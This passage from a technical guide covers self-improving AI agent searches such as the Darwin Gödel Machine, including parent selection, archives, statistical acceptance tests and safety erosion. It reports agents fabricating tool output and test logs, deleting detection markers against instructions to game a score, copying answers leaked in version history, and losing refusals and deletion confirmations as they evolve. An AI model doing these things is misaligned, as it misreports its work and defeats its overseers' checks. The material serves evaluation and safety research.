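| 0.40 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 58% | 33% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 20% | 6% |

The search is more likely to pick the agent that scores 0.40 than the best agent, because the best agent has already had nine working children. Even the agent that scores 0.20 has a one-in-five chance of being picked.

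The rule counts only working children, so a parent whose edits always break the code keeps its full weight and can go on wasting rounds. The fixed midpoint of 0.5 also means that the formula barely distinguishes between good agents. Scores of 0.80 and 0.95 give values of s of 0.95 and 0.99. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed midpoint with the average of the three best scores in the archive, which rises as the agents improve. With that version, the chances in the table would be 15%, 55% and 30%.

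### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. These 2025 results come from models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes in both experiments and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

The SWE-bench scores come from a subset of the benchmark. On Polyglot, the search used only 50 tasks, on which the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The full-benchmark score of 30.7% is the better estimate, because the search chose its winner on those 50 tasks. In three repeated runs, the score on those 50 tasks averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

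A good engineer might have made most of the changes that led to the winning agents. The agents learned to view a file by line range and to replace a single piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues made the original agent write all the changes, the scores reached only 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the small Polyglot set. The later agents were therefore better at the tasks and apparently also better at improving themselves. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

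An evolved scaffold might suit only the model it evolved with. The agent from the SWE-bench run did well after a change of model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent on the same model. With o3-mini the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. The agent from the Polyglot run gained much less. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it solved 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet 36.8%, compared with 35.6%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot differences of just over one point are weak support. A company that changes an evolved agent's model should retest the agent to see whether the gain remains.

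### How a weaker ancestor can lead to a better descendant

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. The outside gate in Zhang and Li's weight-editing experiment used this stricter rule.

For example, suppose the coding assistant fixes 30 of the 60 old bugs. One variant gets a new editing tool that replaces single lines, but its prompt still tells the model to send back whole files. The model often misuses the tool, and the variant fixes only 26 bugs. A child of that variant corrects the prompt and fixes 36. The new prompt would have been useless without the new tool, so the search had to go through the variant that fixed only 26 bugs to reach this one.

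Most weak variants lead nowhere, so a search that keeps them all needs some way to tell which are worth another try. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents gives little help, because it uses an agent's own score and its number of children but not how well those children did. Having nine children lowers an agent's chance of being chosen again by the same amount whether the children are excellent or mediocre.

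The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates a parent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose one variant of the coding assistant fixes 32 bugs and has five children, the best of which fixes 31. Another variant fixes only 27, but its two children fix 33 and 35. The second variant is the better parent by this measure, even though its own score is lower. An agent's own score measures how well it fixes bugs, but the search needs a measure of how good a starting point the agent makes and, if the agent writes its own patches, how good those patches are.

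Zhang and colleagues used a related measure to choose which hyperagents to transfer to the task of grading maths solutions. They looked for the agent whose descendants had improved on it most, and gave less weight to improvements that came many generations later, because the ancestor contributed less to those.

Judging a variant by its descendants has drawbacks. A new variant has no descendants, so the search must create and test some before it can evaluate the variant, and two children are weak evidence. This method may also fill the archive with relatives, because the search makes more attempts on lines that do well. That tendency exists even without such a rule. In the SWE-bench run, agent 24 introduced an important change, and a large share of the later agents descended from it.

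### Ways to keep variants different

If the search builds only on the current best agent, new variants soon become nearly identical. Designers can prevent this in several ways.

An **archive** preserves variants that would otherwise disappear. It is the simplest method, and for the coding assistant it needs little more than disk space, but it does not make the variants different. The Darwin Gödel Machine calls the division by the number of children in its formula a "novelty bonus", but the formula does not compare what agents do, so an archive can contain forty agents that behave almost identically.

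**Islands** are groups that evolve separately, which Liang and colleagues compare to isolated habitats. An early success on one island cannot take over the others. Some systems let a few variants migrate between islands, but migration has to be rare to keep the groups separate, and it can carry a hidden fault as easily as an improvement. The company could run one island on its present supplier's model and another on a competitor's.

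**Species** are groups of similar genomes within one population. McAndrews measures the distance between two pipelines by counting their differences. A difference of one stage adds 1.0, an extra analyser 0.5, each different model 0.4 and each different prompt 0.2, while differences in temperature and number of attempts add little. Parents A and B above use different models as generator and refiner and differ by one attempt, so their distance is 0.9 if their prompts and temperatures match. The search adjusts the distance limit for membership so that there are always three to five species, and divides each genome's fitness by the size of its species. A genome with a fitness of 0.80 in a species of ten therefore counts as 0.08, and one with 0.60 in a species of three counts as 0.20. This gives an unusual design time to improve before it must compete with the common one. The distance only measures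 how pipelines are built, so two pipelines with different parts may still make the same mistakes.

**MAP-Elites**, a method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in 2015, sorts variants by what they do. The designer chooses a few traits and divides them into ranges, which gives a grid of behavioural types. Each cell of the grid holds the best variant of its type found so far. For the coding assistant, the traits could be the cost of a job and the number of files that a typical fix changes:

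| | Changes one file | Changes several files |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 per job | 31 bugs fixed | 24 bugs fixed |
| $1 or more per job | 38 bugs fixed | 44 bugs fixed |

A new variant competes only with the occupant of its own cell. A cheap variant that changes one file and fixes 33 bugs replaces an occupant that fixes 31. An expensive variant that changes several files and fixes 40 is discarded, even though it does better than three of the four variants in the grid. The method protects differences only in the chosen traits. If those traits do not include how a variant handles passwords, all four occupants may handle passwords equally badly.

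An archive is the obvious first choice for a company that is starting out, since the company needs a record of every variant for review anyway. A grid makes sense once the company can name a trait it wants to vary, and islands make sense once it has access to more than one model.

### What the archive experiments show

Two studies removed the archive and measured what happened. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times and reported the median score on test tasks, with a 95% confidence interval:

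| Task | With an archive | Without an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) |
| Robotics | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

Both differences were statistically significant. The wide intervals in the last column suggest that runs without an archive sometimes made progress, but not reliably.

In the version without an archive, each new agent replaced the previous one, whatever its score, and became the next parent. One bad edit could therefore undo all earlier progress, and the search could not return to the better version. The experiment removed both the variety of possible parents and the ability to go back, so nobody can tell from these numbers alone how much each contributed.

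Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran an extra version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that helps separate the two. This greedy version keeps the archive, so it can recover from a bad edit, but it always builds on the agent with the best score. The Polyglot scores below come from the small set of 50 tasks.

| Version | Possible parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
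| No archive | Newest agent that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | Best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | Any stored agent, by the formula | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Being able to return to the best agent added about 17 points on SWE-bench and 16 on Polyglot. Also using weaker agents as parents added another 10 and 8. On this reading, most of the archive's benefit came from being able to return to the best agent, which a simple rule such as "keep the old version unless the new one is better" would also allow. The remaining gain is evidence that diversity itself helps.

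That last part of the evidence is less secure. The 8 points on Polyglot are more than three times the standard deviation between repeated runs of the full system, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not report such repeats for the greedy version. If an agent gets a high score by chance, a greedy search also keeps building on it, and a rule that spreads its choices would do better for that reason alone. Another reason for caution is that in the *Hyperagents* trial comparing ways of choosing parents, random choice from the archive was not significantly worse than the researchers' own formula. The greedy version is still the right comparison for a company that wants to know what its own search gains from diversity, because it differs from the full system only in how it chooses parents.

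### Whether diversity also makes the agent safer

Diversity could make an evolving agent safer as well as better at its tasks. If variants fail in different ways, a fault in one won't necessarily affect the others, and the company can switch to another variant when it discovers the fault. The argument is reasonable, but neither archive study tested it. Both measured task scores, and an archive that doubles the number of fixed bugs may not reduce the number of leaked passwords.

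The first half of the argument depends on faults being independent. Suppose the company has three variants check every patch for security holes, and each misses 10% of the holes. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss 0.1% of the holes. But if half of each variant's misses come from a weakness in their shared language model, all three miss about 5%, fifty times as many. A fourth variant on the same model would hardly help. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents solving the tasks in each experiment all ran on the same frozen model, however different their code became.

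McAndrews found a small but clear case of a shared blind spot. Every pipeline he tested failed on the same seven of the 164 HumanEval problems. Five of them seemed to require reasoning that the models lacked. On the other two, every model in the pool invented the same wrong name in its code and repeated the error in every run, even though the models came from three different developers and the error message identified the problem. Using several models makes shared faults less likely but does not rule them out. EvoMAS scored 58.7% on a reasoning benchmark when it could assign different models to different agents, compared with 52.8% for the best single model, but this result does not show whether the mixed teams also had fewer faults in common.

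The evaluator is another source of shared faults, because every variant in the archive was scored on the same tests. If those tests omit something, such as how agents handle passwords, having diverse variants does not make up for the omission.

The argument about fallbacks is stronger, because an archive does let a company restore an earlier agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention this use. But an archive can hold many agents and still contain few useful fallbacks. If agent 24 in the SWE-bench run had introduced a security hole along with its improvement, many of its descendants would probably have it too. The team would need the lineage records to find an agent from another line, and that agent might be much weaker. The team would also need the same version of the language model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

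Diversity can also preserve faults. The rule that gives every stored agent some chance of selection lets a weak variant lead to a better one, but it also gives a chance to a variant that has learned to cheat on its tests, unless someone excludes that variant.

More variants also mean more to inspect. Liang and colleagues showed eight engineers and graduate students a finished run with 50 programs. All of them could read code well and regularly used AI programming tools, but the scores and code changes in the interface overwhelmed them. One said there was lots of information, "but none of it helps me understand". They wanted to know which ideas the programs used and which were promising. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produces about forty working agents, so a reviewer who spends half an hour on each would need about twenty hours.

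The search benefits from having many variants in a sandbox, but the programmers need only one coding assistant. The safety team can therefore leave most of the archive unread and focus on the variant it intends to use, the changes in that variant's lineage, and one tested fallback from a different lineage, preferably one that runs on a different model.

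## Testing whether a variant is really better

Before the safety team replaces an agent with the variant it has picked, it has to establish that the variant is better. The variant's score from the search is probably too high, because the search chose the variant for scoring high.

### Five stages of testing

Testing is expensive and many variants are broken, so most searches test in stages and spend more on the variants that pass. For the coding assistant, the full sequence could look like this:

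| Stage | Test | What it can rule out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Start the variant in the sandbox and have it edit one file | Broken code | It may fix no bugs |
| Small screening set | 10 old bugs | A severe loss of ability | Smaller losses |
| Full selection set | All 60 old bugs | A clear loss on these bugs | The score may be lucky, or the changes may suit only these bugs |
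| Held-out tests | 200 bugs that played no part in the search | Luck or a narrow fit as the main reason for a large gain | Real jobs may differ, and the tests may omit something important |
| Trial in limited use | 5% of new bug reports, with a programmer checking every fix | Frequent failures on real jobs | Rare failures and slow-acting ones |

Screening variants on a small set of tasks saves compute but misjudges many of them. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) ran searches in which a variant had to solve at least four of ten coding tasks before it was tested on fifty more. A variant with a true solve rate of 40% would fail that screen 38% of the time, while one with a true rate of only 20% would pass 12% of the time. Untested tasks counted as failures, so a variant that solved three of the ten entered the archive with a score of 3/60, or 0.05. A very low score in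 such an archive means that the variant failed the screen, and is a poor measure of how good the variant is.

Held-out tests must stay out of the search. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues split the papers for their paper-review task into three sets, one for training, one for scoring possible parents, and one only for the final evaluation. Their robotics test also changed the task. During the search, the agents wrote reward functions that trained a robot to walk forward. In the final test, they had to write one that raised the robot's torso as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps. The hyperagents almost always produced jumping, but the customised Darwin Gödel Machine often produced a robot that only stood tall.

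A trial in limited use, which software engineers call a canary deployment, exposes the variant to jobs that nobody selected as tests. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists canary deployments, held-out regression tests and a way to roll back changes among the things that self-evolving agents still need. The company should assign bug reports to the two versions at random, because otherwise the new one may get the easy jobs. It should also decide in advance which failures end the trial, and store the variant's memory notes separately so that it can remove them if it returns to the old version. Even after 100 jobs without a serious failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

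### How picking the best inflates a score

Suppose a search produces 80 variants that are all equally good. Each has a true success rate of 0.40, and each attempts 50 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.07.

Most variants will score between 0.33 and 0.47, but a search reports the best one. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.43 standard errors above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

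0.40 + 2.43 × 0.069 ≈ 0.57.

An exact calculation gives the same result. It also gives a 92% chance that at least one variant solves 27 or more of the 50 tasks. The search appears to have raised the success rate by 17 points, although all the variants are equally good.

Testing the winner on new tasks removes the illusion. If the company uses 200 new tasks, the winner's expected score is 0.40, because luck on the old tasks doesn't affect the new ones. About 95% of such tests would give a score between 0.33 and 0.47.

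The size of the illusion depends on how many variants compete and how many tasks each attempts:

| Equally good variants | Expected best, 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 800 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The table also shows how a company can spoil its held-out tests. If it tests ten finalists on the same 200 held-out bugs and releases the top scorer, it can again expect that variant to score 0.45 even if all ten have a true rate of 0.40. The company has used those bugs as a selection set, so it needs new ones to get an unbiased estimate.

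The calculation assumes independent errors, but errors in real searches are not independent because all the variants attempt the same tasks, some of which are easy or hard for every variant. Suppose that every variant solves 10 of the 50 tasks, none solves another 20, and each has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. The true average is still 0.40, but the scores vary less and the expected best falls to about 0.51. Real variants also differ in quality, so a winner's lead is usually due to both quality and luck.

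### Luck, easy tasks and narrow changes in published scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both have a score on the Polyglot tasks that guided the search and another on the full benchmark:

| System | Search tasks: start | Search tasks: best agent | Full benchmark: start | Full benchmark: best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.140 | 0.380 | 0.142 | 0.307 |
| Hyperagents (five runs) | 0.140 | 0.340 | 0.084 | 0.267 |

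In both cases the best agent scored 0.073 lower on the full benchmark than on the search tasks. The starting scores suggest different reasons for this gap. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent did equally well on both sets, so the search tasks were apparently no easier than the rest, and nearly the whole gap appeared during the search. The first hyperagent already scored 0.056 higher on the search tasks. If those tasks were easier, the search accounts for only 0.017 of the final gap.

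The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 0.240 on the search tasks and 0.165 overall, so about 69% of the apparent improvement remained. Hyperagents gained 0.200 on the search tasks and 0.183 overall, so about 91% remained.

These percentages are rough. The first agents solved only 7 of the 50 search tasks, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points, as large as the difference that supposedly shows one set of tasks is easier. A set that is no easier for a weak agent may still be easier for a strong one. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, which makes the gaps look smaller than they are. If the benchmark has about 225 tasks, the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent solved roughly 29% of those outside the search set.

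A variant may score lower on new tasks because its first run was lucky, or because the search found changes that help only with the tasks it used. These causes call for different responses, and the company can tell them apart by running the same variant again on the old tasks. If the score falls on the rerun, the first run was lucky. If it holds on the old tasks but falls on comparable new ones, the changes are too narrow.

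Testing a variant on a benchmark that wasn't used to select it is stricter. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the best agent from the SWE-bench search on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Luck on SWE-bench can't explain that gain. The gain was smaller when they ran the best agent from the Polyglot search on SWE-bench, where it solved 24.5% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

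### Comparing a variant with its parent

To measure how much better the new version is than the old one, the company should run both on the same tasks. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that changes one component at a time and tests the old and new versions in the same environments, which makes it possible to attribute a difference in results to that change.

Such a comparison also uses the data better. Suppose the old coding assistant fixes 30 of 60 bugs and the variant fixes 34. The bugs that both versions fix, or both fail to fix, say nothing about which is better. The evidence lies in the bugs on which they disagree:

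| Fixed only by the variant | Fixed only by the old version | Chance of a lead this large if the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6% |
| 6 | 2 | 14% |
| 14 | 10 | 27% |

The net gain is four bugs in every row, and none of the three results would be statistically significant at the common 5% level. The last row should worry the company most, because the new version fails on ten bugs that the old one fixed.

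### Rules for accepting a change

Testing a single change at the 5% significance level is reasonable, but a search tests many. If it tests 80 useless changes at that level, it will accept four on average and has a 98% chance of accepting at least one.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a rule that limits the risk over the whole series. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test, as follows:

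1. The search proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The operator freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the plan for the test.
3. An accounting program reserves part of a fixed error budget before anyone sees a result.
4. Both versions attempt fresh tasks. The candidate replaces the current version only if the evidence passes the threshold that the reserved amount allows.
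5. The program records the spending, even if the test failed or crashed.

If δ is the whole budget, one possible allowance for the kth test is

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 0.05, the first test has at most a 0.025 probability of accepting a change that does not improve the agent, the second at most 0.0083 and the tenth at most 0.00045. The probability of ever accepting such a change is at most the sum of these limits over all the tests, which stays below 0.05 however many tests are run.

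The company may want to stop a test early when the answer is clear. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises its error rate, but Wu and colleagues describe a test that avoids this problem by working like a series of bets. In a simple version, an account starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the candidate solves a task, and shrinks by half whenever only the current version does. If the candidate is no better, the account cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 0.025. The company can therefore check the account after every task and accept the change as soon as the account reaches 40.

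The guarantee holds only if the tests are fresh draws from the kind of work the score is meant to represent. The scoring rule must also stay the same, and the candidate must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of spending. The company must deploy exactly the version that passed. If the company's bug reports change after a new product launch, the old result no longer covers them. The rule limits only how often the company accepts changes that don't help on average, so a change that passes can still cause a rare disaster.

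Wu and colleagues tested the rule on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh draws from a pool of images, and the rule accepted it. The second had gained 0.428 points on the development images used to select it. On fresh draws, it was right 401 times when the current version was wrong, and wrong 405 times when the current version was right. This was a loss of 0.016 points, and the rule rejected it. A later check on other images put the second candidate 0.039 points ahead, so any real difference from the current version was probably too small to matter.

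A larger experiment measured how often such rules make mistakes. The task was to choose a setting for a numerical calculation, and the researchers knew the true value of every option. In one version, a search that adopted changes after a screen of eight tasks adopted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. A search using the full rule never did, but it needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%. In a stricter version of the task, the search made no mistakes with the screen alone, and the extra testing gained nothing.

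Most of the benefit seems to come from testing on fresh data, not from the shrinking budget. In the first version of that experiment, a plain 5% test on fresh data also made no mistakes, and it cost slightly less. In four simulations with made-up scores, the shrinking budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistaken acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also rejected more of the useful changes, so the agents ended up slightly worse.

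A strict rule also needs a lot of test material. Suppose a variant truly fixes 5% more bugs, and the two versions disagree on a fifth of all bugs. To have an 80% chance of accepting the variant, the company would need roughly 630 fresh bugs for its first test and 1,400 for its tenth. Sixty old bugs are far too few. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-improvement can go.

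*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the rule and adds a correction for changes that alter the work the agent is later judged on. For example, programmers might start giving harder bugs to a coding assistant after it improves. According to Wu and colleagues, Sengupta does not prove that the combined method is safe.

It makes sense for a company with limited tests to apply a strict rule at promotion, when a variant moves from the search into real use. Applying the rule during the search would discard weaker variants that sometimes lead to better agents. A search may try hundreds of variants in a month, but the company may release only one or two, so it can save its fresh bugs for testing those.

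### Predicting a result before the test

Another way to use fewer resources is to catch bad changes before testing them. Xie and colleagues added a forecaster, the Improvement Dynamics Model, to the Hyperagents search. It is a small program that uses a language model. Its inputs are a proposed code change, the parent agent's results and the history of earlier changes. For each coding task, it estimates the chance that the new agent will solve it, produce a wrong patch, produce no patch or fail to finish.

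Adding up the estimates gives a predicted score ŷ. The program subtracts its recent average error b, and asks the agent to revise the change once if

ŷ − b < y,

where y is the parent's actual score. Suppose the parent solved four of the ten screening tasks, so y = 0.40. The forecast for the new agent is 0.43, but recent forecasts have been 0.08 too high on average. The corrected forecast is 0.35, and the agent gets the task-by-task predictions and a chance to revise its change. The variant then goes to the real test whatever the second forecast says.

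In one case, an edit had left part of a prompt outside its quotation marks, which broke the program. The agent had detected the error but ran out of tool calls before it could fix it. The forecaster put the chance of an unfinished run at 88% for every task. This forecast triggered a revision in which the agent fixed the error, and the new version solved 11 tasks.

The agent also rewrites the forecaster every five generations. A new version replaces the old one only if it better predicts the results of the next five changes, which serve as a held-out test. The new version had lower error on individual tasks in 19 of 28 such comparisons.

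Xie and colleagues ran each search five times, picked the best agent from each run by its score in the search, and tested it on 166 tasks not used in the search. The starting agent solved 16.3% of them. The median improvement was 5.4 percentage points without the forecaster (to about 22%, or 36 tasks) and 13.3 points with it (to about 30%, or 49 tasks).

The comparison is fair in its choice of tasks but not in the amount of computing. Runs with the forecaster used an average of 170 million tokens, compared with 49 million for runs without it. With no token limit, the search scored 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 without it, a difference of 46%. At an equal number of tokens, the lead was much smaller, with the forecaster raising the best score so far, averaged over the run, by 10.9%.

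It is also unclear how much the forecasts contributed. In another version of the search, the agent reconsidered every change once without seeing a forecast. Its variants solved a median of 29.3% of the ten screening tasks, compared with 29.5% with the forecaster. The forecaster had a small lead over this version in best scores over the run, but the 95% interval for the difference extended well below and well above zero. The held-out comparison of 22% and 30% was between the forecaster and a search with no revisions, so much of the gain may come from having the agent reconsider its changes.

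The forecaster could help the company avoid wasting tests on broken variants, but it should not replace the tests. If the search discarded variants on the forecast alone, it would start to favour changes that get good forecasts, and nobody would collect the test results that reveal the forecaster's errors.

### Two failures of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Better statistics do not help if the score no longer measures the work. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced two examples.

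The first began as an error by the language model. When the record of a job became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example from Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the model ran no tests but wrote output showing that six had passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had supposedly verified and why such a fast result was expected.

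The invented log became part of the text that the model read at later steps. Sakana AI reports that the agent then continued as if its code changes had passed all the tests. The false log could not raise the agent's score directly, because the benchmark ran its own tests on the finished code, although Sakana AI presents this as a case of the agent cheating on its score. The log mainly misled the agent, but the same error would also mislead people at a company that relies on an agent's own report that all tests passed.

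The second failure came from an attempt to fix the first. The researchers started a new search that scored agents on avoiding invented tool use. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's control code wrote markers into the record. A model that imitated a tool call in its own text tended to copy the markers too, so a checking program looked for markers in that text. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn up to two points on each. The first point depended on the absence of invented calls, and the second on whether the model used a tool at every step.

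After 150 rounds, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried ways to remove invented ones from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. The second deleted the markers from the control code, against instructions. The model then had no markers to copy into its invented calls, so the checking program did not detect those calls. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a "structured format".

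The archive recorded the agent's lineage, including its parent and every line that each change had added or removed. A reviewer could find the trick by tracing the perfect score back to the edit that produced it, with only two changes to read. Sakana AI says that this case was "easily detected" and that preventing such attempts needs more work.

Finding this case does not show that reviewers would have found others. The researchers had invented the markers and prohibited their removal, so they knew what to look for. A perfect score also attracts attention, while a cheat that raises a score from 1.3 to 1.5 does not. In a lineage of thirty changes, such a cheat could be spread over several harmless-looking edits. Known cases also include only the cheats that people managed to detect. If a search produced ten cheats and reviewers noticed only the three obvious ones, every known case would look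 easy to detect.

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch cheating by having someone outside the review plant known cheats in copies of real lineages. If the reviewers find twelve of twenty planted cheats, they probably miss a good share of the real ones too, and perhaps a larger share, since planted cheats may be more obvious.

The test's design contributed to the failure. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that agents cheated more often when it was not hidden. But the check relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit. If the evaluator had compared the agent's text with an external log of the real tool calls, deleting the markers would have achieved nothing.

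### An answer key left in the container

A test can also fail because its builders made a mistake. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, were studying whether poisoned benchmarks can corrupt self-modifying agents when they found an accidental leak in the Hyperagents code. Each coding task gave the agent a project folder without the hidden tests or the reference solution, but the folder's version history still contained both. In some trial runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered the answers from that history. The original Darwin Gödel Machine code had the same fault.

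The fix is to remove the history before the agent gets the folder. Roesner and Kohno did this for their own experiments and reported the problem to the Hyperagents researchers, who confirmed the fault and the fix.

The leak may have inflated earlier Polyglot scores, but its discovery does not show that it did. The original experiments used o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Roesner and Kohno point out that these older models may not have exploited the leak. Large-scale copying is also unlikely, because an agent that copied the solution every time would have solved nearly everything, and the best agents solved about 30%. Occasional copying is still possible. Zhang and colleagues have published their experiment logs, so anyone can search them for commands that read the version history. The leak may also have affected the coding results of Xie and colleagues, who built on the Hyperagents code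 and used o3-mini for the tasks. The paper review, robotics and maths grading results did not depend on these project folders.

Held-out tasks would not have revealed the leak, because an agent that has learned to look up answers does just as well on new tasks if their folders also contain the answers. For the same reason, comparing results on the search tasks with results on the full benchmark can't show whether any agent copied answers. The leak would also distort the measured effect of changing models. If a company moved an old agent to a newer model, it might see a large gain that came partly from the newer model being better at finding the answers.

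*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) identifies the risk that an agent will obtain answers directly instead of doing the task. The system it describes keeps its safeguards where the agent cannot edit them and scans the records of test runs for signs of cheating. The company can add a simple check of its own by making a copy of the test setup and placing distinctive wrong solutions wherever an answer might leak. An honest agent has no reason to submit one of these solutions, so if one appears in the agent's work, the company knows that the agent copied it.

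## Checking that safety holds as performance rises

A variant can pass every performance test without cheating and still be less safe than its parent. Testing the coding assistant on the sixty old bugs does not show whether it would write malware on request or ask before deleting a customer's files.

### How selection wears away an untested behaviour

Suppose the original assistant always asks for confirmation before it deletes anything. No test rewards this habit, so an edit can remove it by accident without lowering the score. If each generation has even a 1% chance of losing the habit and nothing restores it, the habit has only about a 45% chance of surviving 80 generations.

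The habit of asking before deleting disappears faster if it lowers the assistant's score. Suppose three of the sixty old bugs require the assistant to delete a file. Nobody answers its request for permission during a test, so it fails all three. A variant that deletes without asking fixes three more bugs, and the search builds on that variant, even with no attacker and no fault in the search.

Safety can also decline without any competition between variants. An agent that stores its successful jobs accumulates examples where acting was right, but none that show when to stop. Shao and colleagues suspect that a shared weakness underlies such cases. Developers usually add safety training late in a model's development, and further optimisation for task success easily weakens it.

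To look for this effect, they measured the safety of several self-improving systems before and after the systems improved themselves. The three systems below did so on ordinary coding tasks. The refusals are responses to RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as ransomware. Attack success is the share of responses that a judge model rated as a success for the attacker.

| What changed | Task score | Refusals | Attack success |
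|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding model) | 54.0% → 72.6% on maths problems | 31.3% → 0.6% | – |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 46.0% → 60.0% on 50 SWE-bench tasks | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 81.6% → 93.3% on HumanEval validation problems | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

Anyone who watched only the second column would have approved all three.

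### Retraining on self-made tasks

In Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns from solving them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four published models trained this way with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The researchers also reran the training of two models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually throughout.

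The self-made problems contained nothing harmful. The researchers also trained the starting model to imitate the correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. The share of safe answers fell further, to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original training. They conclude that the pressure to optimise may be the main cause. The experiment shows that safety can decline without harmful data or reinforcement learning, but it does not show what the training changes inside the model. A plausible explanation is that each training step adjusts weights that the model also uses to recognise harmful requests, and nothing in the training restores them.

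SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, retrains on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. In 140 risky situations, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after retraining. With phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Some of the overall increase may reflect greater skill, because SEAgent's success on tasks in a code editor had tripled, and an agent can do little harm with a program it cannot operate. But SEAgent also began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

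### Memories of successful work

SE-Agent is a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 SWE-bench tasks, using a model with 480 billion parameters. They then added the resulting strategies and memories to the prompt for each malicious request, without changing the model's weights. The model refused 159 of the 160 requests without these additions and 87 with them. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33, and the other 40 responses counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks.

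The memories described how to finish software jobs, and the prompt told the agent that it could learn from them. A request for ransomware also looks like a software job. However, the second prompt was much longer than the first, and length alone can weaken a model's behaviour.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience from harmless tasks makes agents more likely to carry out harmful ones. Their agents gathered experience from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, then received harmful tasks. On a benchmark for browser agents, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without experience and 51% with it. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 17% without experience, 22% with it, and 17% with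 the extra instructions. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the experience rather than its length.

Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. In most of them, the retrieved experience had supplied steps for carrying out a task, a pattern they call execution bias. A minority had a less worrying cause. In these, the experience had taught the agent the correct output format, so it could complete a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to complete. This accounted for 39% of the cases for Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the household tests. Retrieving more memories at once also made the agents less safe, even though every memory was harmless.

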